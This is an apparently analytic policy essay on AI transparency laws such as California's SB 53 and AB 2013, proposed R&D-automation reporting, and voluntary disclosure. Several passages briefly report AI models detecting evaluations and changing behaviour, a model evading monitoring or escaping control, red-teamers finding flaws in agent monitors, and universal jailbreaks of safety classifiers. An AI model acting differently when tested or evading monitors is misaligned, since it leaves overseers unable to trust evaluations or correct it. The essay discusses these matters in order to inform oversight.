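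Usage may be the most valuable category for a regulator because measures such as the proportion of changes that a human reviews would stay informative however capable the models became. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may score close to the maximum on the tests the paper recommends, and a regulator can't use a test that every model passes to anticipate problems with the next one.

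They also cite evidence that outsiders find problems insiders have missed. David Rein of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic allowed that exercise, but a regulator could not count on the same cooperation from a developer with something to hide.

### A proposal for reporting on AI that builds AI

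Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to make some of this reporting compulsory. Its detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that an ARI framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

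The plan copies the financial reporting that American public companies do. An AI developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would report any material change within four business days. The quarterly filing would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a human had examined. The developer would also have to address whether people can intervene before it uses that output, and whether the volume and speed of the work leave them time to check it properly.

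Suppose one filing shows that people reviewed 40% of the AI's output, and the next shows that they reviewed 5% while the computing power for autonomous work doubled. An official could see that oversight was weakening without understanding how any model works. She would still need an expert to judge whether the remaining checks were good enough.

ARI gives three reasons for singling out automated research. It could speed up every other risk, perhaps faster than officials can update standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting becomes more necessary as the time left to establish it runs out. Finally, the filings would provide evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. ARI thinks reporting has to be mandatory and uniform because developers have incentives to keep this evidence private. A company that volunteered it might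 reveal its research strategy to a competitor that disclosed nothing, whereas a common rule would put every developer in the same position.

The measurements need work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies could track, drawn from controlled experiments, staff surveys, records of researchers' time, and organizational facts such as spending. ARI would use companies' own estimates only to supplement figures that an auditor can check. This seems sensible, as Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain would be hard for outsiders to reproduce.

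### Whether governments could lose the ability to act

So far the argument has been that information helps governments make better rules. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the more drastic argument that without this information, governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Barnett asks whether governments could still halt development if they later decided that the risks were unacceptable, without assuming that they should halt it today.

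A government that learned of a dangerous model after training would have a much harder time containing it than one that learned of it before. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which a government can find and monitor, but that a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

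Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At a constant threefold rate, a company could match a model trained at the American threshold of 10^26 operations after about two years, using a tenth of the computing power. At the sixtyfold rate, it could do so after about seven months. In either case the new model would fall well below the threshold, and officials might not know they needed to lower it.

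Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, along with whistleblower protection. He also suggests going further, with outside audits, staff interviews, or inspectors stationed permanently at the companies, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. He wants governments to act early because there are no clear "points of no return", and they may discover only afterward that they have passed one.

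One objection to this reasoning is that uncertainty about a deadline could justify almost any precaution at any time. The reasoning is more persuasive for reporting, which imposes a fairly small burden and can be reversed, than for the restrictions on chips and research that a full halt would need. Barnett concedes that his hardware measures would be less useful to governments willing to accept lower levels of assurance. He also acknowledges that existing tests often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk, so a government could have full reports and still not recognize when to act.

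### Does the information have to be public?

Officials can learn what a company knows without anyone publishing it. The filings ARI proposes would be confidential, with public summaries required only for information about safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) suggested that the government use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require reports on cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive risks. Inspectors or evaluators with access to a company could also see a great deal without creating a document that others could read.

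The four premises therefore support a duty to inform the government more directly than a duty to inform the public. Publication can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. Publishing details of safeguards could also help a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest briefly delaying the publication of some details.

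*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public disclosure about automated research, with some particularly sensitive information reserved for the US government, because disclosure would inform policymakers and help independent scientists work on alignment and security. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, and as part of that agreement anyone could see roughly whatever an AI researcher at a company can see and run the same experiments. If one side disliked something the other was doing, they could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. A country that tried this alone would give its research away to its rivals.

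Publication also lets citizens check what their government does with its access. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The system may help federal officials understand the models better, but the public cannot tell whether their decisions are sound. A government could publish its criteria and a summary of its decisions without revealing developers' secrets.

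### Could governments just test released models?

Governments could test models once they are on the market instead of demanding reports. Developers would avoid the paperwork, and officials would not have to rely on a company's word. Officials would also get direct evidence of what a model can do, as AISI's work on hacking shows.

Proponents of visibility reply that such testing comes too late, because the developer may already have used the model for months to train a successor. Testers with only customers' access may also miss weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful requests and responses. The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen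 their safeguards.

Tests also reveal little about a company's conduct. ARI argues that the government needs to both test models and examine developers. A test can show that a model has passed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing about it. Examiners can find that the company never ran the tests it promised. ARI would have federal examiners supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. This would take expert staff, and critics of disclosure doubt that governments can find them.

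Reports and tests also require some decisions in advance. A regulator cannot compare two companies' figures on automation, for example, until it has defined what counts as autonomous work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes one blueprint for federal rules for not stating the prerequisites for its evaluations, comparable transparency reports and audits. Governments must therefore make some choices about standards before the information arrives.

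How much testing can replace reporting depends on where the danger arises. Access to a model shortly before release might give officials most of the information they need about an ability such as hacking, which shows up in a well-designed test. But that access would reveal almost nothing about whether anyone is checking the work of an AI system that is training its successor.

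## The case that disclosure slows developers without reducing risk

The argument that disclosure slows developers without making anyone safer has three premises:

1. Reporting takes up the time of scarce experts and can delay releases.
2. A report reduces risk only if someone who reads it can interpret it.
3. The officials who receive the reports lack the skill to do so.

If all three are true, a reporting duty slows developers and does little to reduce risk. Even someone who fears an AI catastrophe could accept this argument and conclude that a company's safety staff should spend their time testing models instead of filling in forms.

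The second premise is too strong, because companies sometimes change their behavior before anyone reads their reports. The critics need only the weaker claim that most of the benefit of disclosure depends on a competent reader.

### Who holds which premise

Few people hold all three views. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, comes closest. It calls regulators a "B-team" that cannot keep up with the industry's "A-team", since anyone with an AI developer's skills would probably take a better-paid job at an AI company. It also complains that regulators typically focus on paperwork errors and that their rules stifle meaningful advances.

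Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of AI regulation on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right," as Futurism quoted him. According to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023), he thought nobody outside the industry knew enough to define "reasonable boundaries" for AI. His remark applies better to rules that set limits than to rules that require disclosure, since a legislature can ask a question without knowing the answer.

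Regulators' lack of skill can also be a reason to hire people who have it. Britain founded the institute now called AISI six months after Schmidt spoke, and an agency that receives no information has little reason to employ anyone who could interpret it. The argument from ignorance may also weaken the case for trusting companies' own boundaries, because an official who cannot interpret a test result cannot judge whether those boundaries are reasonable. The critics' best answer is probably the R Street column's point about pay, since companies may hire away the specialists a government trains.

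Officials' ignorance matters most when filings are confidential. Academics, journalists and rival developers can read a public system card, but if the staff of California's Office of Emergency Services do not understand a confidential summary of internal risk, perhaps nobody outside the company will.

Other critics care more about the burden. Perault's *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that disclosure mandates bring users minimal benefit and could overwhelm startups. This argument does not rely on officials being ignorant. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, warned a congressional subcommittee about delay. His *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) argues that contradictory state laws could force companies to alter their training schedules, and that no company can afford 50 separate training runs. But he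 wants Congress to govern frontier development, so he evidently thinks federal officials could learn to do it. He would even encourage states to require disclosure in particular contexts. He objects to laws that change how a company trains its models, which a reporting duty need not do. A developer can train one model and send much the same report to every state.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* agrees with critics that SB 53 consumes executives' attention. It also argues that a similar law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster and would only have created an appearance of oversight. But it reaches the opposite conclusion from the critics, that lawmakers should add performance standards and stronger enforcement. Even if disclosure alone achieves little, it does not follow that lawmakers should abandon it.

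### What developers can report and agencies can use

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give a much more detailed account of how disclosure can fail in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). The group, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, asks whether each popular proposal for regulating AI is technically feasible, whether institutions could carry it out, and whether it would undermine its own aims.

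A disclosure rule is technically feasible only if developers can produce the information it requires. Some rules require too much information. A model learns from trillions of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and may make millions of predictions a day on a large platform, so explaining every prediction could be prohibitively expensive. Other rules require forecasts. Under federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments, for instance, developers should outline a project's potential impacts or risks, but Guha and colleagues question whether developers can know in advance which impacts are likely and how serious they will be. Still other rules require developers to explain how a model reaches its answers, but researchers do not agree on how to measure that kind of understanding.

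SB 53 mostly avoids the problems of volume and explanation because it requires summaries of tests and policies. It still requires forecasting, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction about an event that may never have happened before. Guha and colleagues note that American securities law protects companies whose forward-looking statements turn out to be wrong. SB 53 has a similar exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

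Whether a rule is feasible depends on the agency that has to carry it out. To lawmakers, disclosure seems to require little work from the agency because the company collects the information. The agency can demand everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding how developers build language models, but to set a safety standard it has to specify what companies must do. Disclosure also needs less political agreement, since lawmakers who disagree about whether police should use facial recognition may still agree that police should disclose their use of it.

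Disclosure is more expensive when an agency wants reports it can use. The agency has to know what to ask for, which is hard without expertise or some idea of what companies are building. It also needs auditors or whistleblowers to find false statements and omissions. An agency could skip verification, but Guha and colleagues question whether unreliable disclosures are useful.

The main example is the federal government's attempt to list its own uses of AI. Before agencies had to publish such lists, about 30 Stanford students spent more than a year compiling one. A 2020 executive order then required agencies to publish their own, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. The example shows how hard it is to define AI consistently across hundreds of offices. It is weaker evidence about frontier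 developers, since laws like SB 53 cover only a handful of companies and use a numerical threshold to identify them.

Guha and colleagues draw on earlier research to say that effective disclosure requires readers who can understand the information, act on it and verify it. In American financial disclosure, professional analysts turn complicated filings into signals such as share prices, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Frontier AI has fewer such readers, and SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under the act.

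They also recommend asking how well a model performs before asking how its developer built it. Meta once trained a language model on carefully chosen scientific papers, and it still produced false scientific information. Someone who knew only about the training data would probably have expected better. SB 53 does fairly well on this point because it requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments.

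### How disclosure can defeat itself

Guha and colleagues also argue that disclosure can make some problems worse. Attackers may use published details to manipulate a system. If every release requires a lot of manual paperwork, developers will be slower to release updates, which often fix important flaws. SB 53 creates some risk of delay by requiring a new transparency report whenever a developer releases a substantially modified model. A company might have to finish a report before shipping an urgent safety fix, although a small fix would presumably not count as a substantial modification.

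A very demanding disclosure rule can work like a licensing system, because only companies that can afford to comply will develop AI. Large incumbents would benefit most. Guha and colleagues saw this pattern in the federal inventory, where large agencies complied more easily than small ones. Publication can also help competitors coordinate. Guha and colleagues cite a study of retail gasoline, which found that mandatory price disclosure softened competition, particularly in poorer areas.

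A final danger is that lawmakers may pass a disclosure law as a substitute for a rule that limits what companies do, because disclosure is easier to pass. Guha and colleagues, for example, consider transparency about environmental harm a poor replacement for cleaner power or a carbon tax.

Even so, they do not reject disclosure. They expect the public would learn a lot about AI's relative dangers from a system for reporting harms, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for drugs. Incident reports avoid some of the difficulties they describe, since a developer reporting an event does not have to predict one.

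### Three gaps in training-data laws

Two of the same researchers also worked on *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of laws that require developers to describe their training data. It identifies three fallacies, each a gap between what such a law is supposed to deliver and what it does deliver. Its main American example is California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data.

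- **The specification gap** separates a law's goal from the information it requires. A person who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data needs some way to search the dataset. AB 2013 requires only a general statement about whether the data include personal information.
- **The enforcement gap** separates the duty on paper from what happens to a company that ignores it. AB 2013 assigns enforcement to no particular agency. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest summary might meanwhile expose the developer to a far more expensive copyright suit, so breaking the disclosure law could be the rational choice.
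- **The impact gap** separates disclosure from better conduct. Customers may not understand a summary, and if every good model learned from most of the internet, they have no alternative to switch to. Developers can also comply by listing thousands of sources or by using a phrase such as "publicly available online content".

Developers' claims about their training data are especially hard to verify. A model can learn from a document without reproducing it, so an outsider who has access only to the model usually cannot prove that a developer left something out of its disclosure. Shen and colleagues add that government agencies have few if any AI experts who could investigate.

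The enforcement gap is narrower under SB 53 because it names the attorney general as enforcer and sets much higher penalties. Outsiders can also check some claims about a released model's abilities by testing it. But the specification gap remains, because a complete and truthful framework can describe an approach that does not work.

Shen and colleagues recommend improving transparency laws rather than abandoning them. They call for one clear goal for each disclosure, a standard format, an agency with enough resources to enforce the law, and support for outside readers such as journalists, academics and nonprofits. The last recommendation partly answers the argument that officials cannot interpret disclosures, because people outside government could interpret them too.

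### When a skilled reader is not enough

Hiring experts would not help if the information itself became unreliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this happens as AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. The paper compares six oversight arrangements, from courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and finds a different obstacle in each.

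| Kind of opacity | What stops the overseer | Example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | A company keeps understandable information secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| **Complexity** | There are too many systems to review properly | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorized by the FDA | Partly |
| **Regulatory** | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical rules without democratic debate | EU AI Act | Partly |
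| **Epistemic** | Tests can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent | Nuclear-style inspections applied to AI | No |
| **Adversarial** | The model detects a test and changes its behavior | AISI's evaluations | No |
| **Self-referential** | The developer sets, runs and interprets its own tests | Voluntary commitments | No |

Adversarial opacity is the biggest challenge to the case for disclosure. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognized evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, an honest report of the test will mislead even an expert. Rost argues that even full access to the model's weights and training logs might not reveal what it will do in use.

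But the developer relies on the same tests, so it has this problem too. That would also cast doubt on Schmidt's view that companies understand their technology well enough to set their own limits. Rost rates voluntary commitments the worst of the six arrangements, so his argument gives little support to leaving developers alone.

Rost presents his conclusions as hypotheses. He designed the framework and made all the ratings himself, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of capable AI from those of weak institutions. The most capable systems in his sample are also subject to the weakest oversight. He concedes that without the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases would not support even a hypothesis that oversight weakens as capability grows.

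He also points out that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works, so ignorance need not make oversight useless. If a developer reported that a model had repeatedly evaded its monitoring, a regulator with enough legal authority could stop its use until someone found out why. Some harmless systems might be stopped too, but the information would still reduce risk without anyone fully understanding the model, which is a counterexample to the critics' second premise. SB 53 does not give the office that receives such reports the power to order a shutdown.

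### How a misread report can be worse than none

A misread report can do harm, whereas the critics' argument so far implies that an unread one is merely a waste. The most common harm is probably false reassurance. When Customs and Border Protection left facial scanning off its list, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the agency did not use it. Guha and colleagues also describe research in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and their clients felt less comfortable turning it down. A developer that has published a frank account of a model's dangers might similarly feel freer to release the model, though the research did not involve AI companies.

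The opposite mistake is to overreact to a result because it came without a comparison. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training. The press covered the study widely, and Guha and colleagues write that reports like it contributed to proposals to ban or license language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Models have become far more capable since, so this comparison can't be used to judge the danger today. But an official who overlooked the caveats on AISI's test of Mythos Preview could make the same kind of mistake.

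Officials who cannot judge the substance of a report can still check whether it arrived on time and has no blank sections. If that is all they check, companies will put their effort into completing forms. Readers may also start to ignore routine notices, as many people have with California's cancer warnings and European cookie notices.

Companies that expect to be misunderstood have a reason to write less clearly. A statement that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attacks can end up in a headline or a lawsuit, while a statement that testing found no unacceptable risk gives an opponent little to quote. Some companies instead report too much. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it carried less risk of a penalty than leaving it out. Vague or padded reports are less useful to everyone, so a few unskilled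 readers can reduce what skilled readers learn.

A standard format could prevent some of these errors. If every report on hacking had to state the number of attempts, the computing budget, the defenses in place and the results of earlier models, even a non-specialist would have some basis for comparison.

### What reporting costs

There is much less evidence that disclosure slows developers than that officials struggle to interpret reports. Perault calls compliance potentially "extraordinarily expensive" but gives no estimate. Frazier predicts delays, but the closest thing to data in his statement is a footnote citing a study of European privacy law and mobile apps. Perault, Frazier and the R Street columnist cite no study that has measured a slowdown in frontier development.

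A rough calculation can indicate the scale of compliance costs for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. Suppose that a developer needs 5 to 20 full-time staff to write its framework, transparency reports and confidential filings, that each costs $500,000 a year including overheads, and that lawyers and other outside help cost $500,000 to $2 million. These figures are assumptions, and the upper ones are deliberately generous to the critics.

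| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Outside help | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| **Total per year** | **$3 million** | **$12 million** |
| Share of $500 million revenue | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Share of $10 billion revenue | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Large developers were already writing frameworks and system cards before the law required them, so the law accounts for only part of this spending. If two-thirds of the work would happen anyway, the law's extra cost falls to between $1 million and $4 million, or 0.2% to 0.8% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

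The burden of disclosure is probably greater than the salaries spent on it, because the people who can explain a dangerous-capability test are often the people who run it, and a company cannot quickly hire more of them. Skeptics can fairly argue, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge, that the same resources might instead make the product safer.

Delay could cost about as much as staff. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, each week's delay would cost about $1.9 million, or 0.4% of annual revenue. But SB 53 delays a release only if the model is ready before the report is, because the law does not make developers wait for approval.

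These costs are small compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent. Disclosure costing $1 million to $12 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced a developer's yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the law's threshold for a catastrophe, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether disclosure reduces the risk by that much. A critic who thinks officials will learn nothing from the reports can reply that the reduction is zero, so even $1 million is too much. For large developers, the case against disclosure therefore depends far more on whether the reports are useless than on their cost.

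Perault argues that compliance is harder for startups, which may not even have a general counsel, than for large companies with legal and policy teams, and that rules differing from state to state would make it harder still. If compliance diverts small companies from building products, the market could become more concentrated. But SB 53's computing threshold excludes nearly all startups, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller frontier developers from the most demanding duties. Perault's objection applies more strongly to AB 2013, which covers generative AI developers much more broadly.

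### Trade secrets and security

Disclosure can also expose a company's trade secrets. xAI, which develops the model Grok, sued to block California's AB 2013 around the time the law took effect. According to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company considers the required summaries a forced disclosure of trade secrets that violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property. He describes the law as modest on its face. CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. The group says Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

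Confidential filing reduces the risk of exposing developers' secrets but does not remove it. Guha and colleagues note that companies use the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress intended for public accountability, to spy legally on competitors. SB 53 exempts developers' filings from California's equivalent law and lets companies redact their public documents. Redaction makes those documents less useful, because an expert judging the risk needs the same details about safeguards and dangerous abilities that an attacker would want. Guha and colleagues also raise the concern that publishing technical details could help competitors in other countries.

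### Free speech and the a16z proposal

The objection most likely to change American law is that disclosure rules force companies to speak. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
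- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

Courts have made the lenient test harder to use since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices at crisis pregnancy centers because abortion is controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a state law that required social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech and misinformation. In another case it blocked a duty to assess online risks to children. Perault argues that required predictions about AI safety would also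 fail, because they oblige a company to express a view on a disputed subject. He adds that the Ninth Circuit applied these limits even to reports that only the government would see.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, is the first major test of such a law for AI. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Knight Institute argued in a brief supporting transparency laws that a few large companies control information the public needs and that such laws help people make informed decisions (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Can California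 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28.

A ruling on climate disclosure may be a better guide to the future of SB 53. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had partly won in the Ninth Circuit on November 9. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that requiring companies to report indirect emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violated the First Amendment.

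If judges treated AI the same way, they might view a report that a model had escaped its developer's control like a company's report of its own emissions, and a published assessment of catastrophic risk like the climate-risk report. California could answer that SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe policies and assessments they already have. In the social media case, the court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing policies. But SB 53 also makes developers use the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues.

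Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts, which companies that train base models would publish with each release. It could list the model's training data cutoff, release date and supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and perhaps the model's scores on well-established benchmarks. Startups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt, and any further disclosure would be voluntary.

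The venture capital firm a16z invests in startups and would gain from lighter rules, but its proposal would avoid several of the problems critics describe. The facts are cheap to collect, easy to understand and mostly easy to check. SB 53 already requires some of them, including the release date and supported languages, even from smaller frontier developers. The fact sheet would help customers choose a model, but officials would learn almost nothing from it about catastrophic risk, because it omits dangerous abilities, safeguards, incidents and internal use. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments, but the facts easiest to defend in court may be the least useful for preventing a disaster.

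## The case for volunteering information to forestall regulation

Perault's fact sheet would leave almost all disclosure about dangerous abilities to the companies' discretion. Some people think companies should use that freedom to volunteer a good deal of information before a law compels them to. Volunteering could have three quite different effects:

- It could remove the need for a law, because the public would already have most of what the law would provide.
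- It could shape the law, because legislators often copy practices that companies have already tried.
- It could buy time, so that officials can learn enough to write a good law later.

People who favor volunteering information don't always make clear whether they want a company to avoid a disclosure law or to make its own practices the legal minimum. A new law would defeat the first aim but achieve the second.

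### Who has argued for what

President Donald Trump has come closest to arguing that voluntary measures can replace a law. On September 29, 2026, after six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, he praised developers' "tremendous self-policing". He also continues to oppose federal legislation on AI, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. None of the executives Duball quotes said they had signed to avoid legislation, and the possibility that the accord will forestall it does not show that this was their motive.

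Others expect voluntary measures to lead to a law. The law firm Skadden's client alert *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that a voluntary testing scheme Trump ordered in June could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the September accord binding. California's SB 53 has already made developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory.

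The argument about buying time is mostly implicit. Duball calls the accord a "stopgap", but his reason is that Congress is deadlocked, not that officials need to learn more. The California working group did want officials to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but partly through compulsory disclosure.

### How volunteering could prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies can head off a law. The model is about pollution, but the reasoning also applies to disclosure. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Because a campaign takes time and money and may fail, companies can prevent one by offering less than a law would demand, as long as they offer enough that campaigning for the rest isn't worthwhile.

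The model borrows from the economics of competition, in which an established company may try to keep a rival out of its market, for example by building so much capacity that the rival could not make a profit. In Maxwell and colleagues' version, the public takes the place of the rival, and companies keep it out of politics by making people better off, so that people have less to gain from a campaign.

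An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a law that required developers to disclose certain information would be worth 100 to the public. A campaign for the law would cost 24 and have a 0.6 chance of success. If companies volunteer information worth *v*, a successful campaign would gain only the remaining 100 − *v*. Advocates therefore campaign only if

0.6 × (100 − *v*) > 24.

The campaign is worth its cost whenever *v* is less than 60. If the companies volunteer nothing, advocates campaign, and the public can expect 0.6 × 100 − 24 = 36. If the companies volunteer 60, the campaign is no longer worth its cost, and the public gets 60 for certain. That is more than the 36 it could expect from campaigning, though less than the 100 a law would give it.

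The companies may do better too. If every unit of benefit cost them the same to provide, they would be indifferent between providing 60 units for certain and facing a 60% chance of having to provide 100. But they would presumably volunteer the cheapest information first, and they would avoid the cost of fighting the campaign.

Companies volunteer more when they take the threat of a law more seriously. If a president's opposition cut the campaign's chance of success to 0.3, the companies would need to volunteer only 20. If public alarm halved the cost of campaigning, they would need to volunteer 80. People who want more voluntary disclosure therefore have a reason to keep the threat of legislation credible, and a company that lobbies effectively against any law can disclose less.

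### How the bargain can fail

The public's gain in this example depends on the companies keeping their word. If advocates accept the 60 and disband, and the companies then stop disclosing, the public is left with nothing. Advocates could start again, but if public attention had moved on and a new campaign cost 60 or more, campaigning would not be worthwhile even with the full 100 to gain.

Advocates who foresee this will discount the offer. If they think there is an even chance that the companies will withdraw the information before it is useful, an offer of 60 is worth only 30 to them. They will campaign, because 0.6 × (100 − 30) is 42, which is more than 24. To stop them, the companies would have to promise 120, more than the law would provide. The companies could solve the problem by making their promise hard to break, but the obvious way to do that is to make it legally enforceable. SB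 53 partly does this by penalizing large developers that breach their own frameworks.

Companies can also undermine the arrangement by refusing to join. If five similar companies are each supposed to volunteer 12 and one refuses, the total falls to 48, and the campaign is worthwhile again because 0.6 × 52 is 31.2. The other four could restore the total by volunteering 15 each, but the fifth would then escape the law without volunteering anything. Each company would like to be the one that stays out, and if enough expect the others to stay out, none has a reason to volunteer anything. The loss would be larger if the company that refused were the most dangerous.

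Misleading information can be worse for the public than no information. Suppose the companies' reports look as if they are worth 60 but leave out so much that they are really worth 20. Advocates who believe the reports won't campaign for regulation, and the public will get 20 instead of the 36 it could have expected from a campaign. In this example, the companies could exaggerate a little without making the public worse off, but the public loses whenever the reports are really worth less than 36. This danger is greater for AI than for pollution, because outsiders can measure what comes out of a chimney but usually can't tell which tests a developer left out of its report.

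Another difficulty is that when a developer volunteers evidence that its model is dangerous, readers may decide that a law is more necessary than they had thought. The pollution model does not have this problem, because a factory that voluntarily cuts its emissions leaves less pollution for a law to deal with. If the information in the example persuaded advocates that a law would be worth 150, they would campaign even after receiving 60, because 0.6 × (150 − 60) is 54. A company whose only aim was to prevent a law would therefore prefer to volunteer reassuring information, which may be the least useful kind for officials.

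### Do voluntary efforts weaken demand for a law?

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their model in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by rising membership in conservation groups. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat, but weaker evidence that their response prevents a law.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. Both versions support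 the idea that holdouts can weaken an industry's attempt to forestall regulation.

In a later paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) found little evidence of the effect among the general public. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, people who learned about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste rated the company as more moral and credible, but their support for a bottle-deposit law did not change significantly. The other tested Walmart's efforts to limit insecticides that harm bees, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Support for regulation rose slightly, by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues also tried to replicate the earlier finding about industry-wide programs, but found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who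 passed a check that they had taken in the information.

The Walmart experiment suggests why the total effect is so small. Participants who learned about the company's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, a view associated with more support.

I expect officials and advocacy groups to matter more than general public opinion in a technical dispute about AI, but Kim and colleagues did not test either group.

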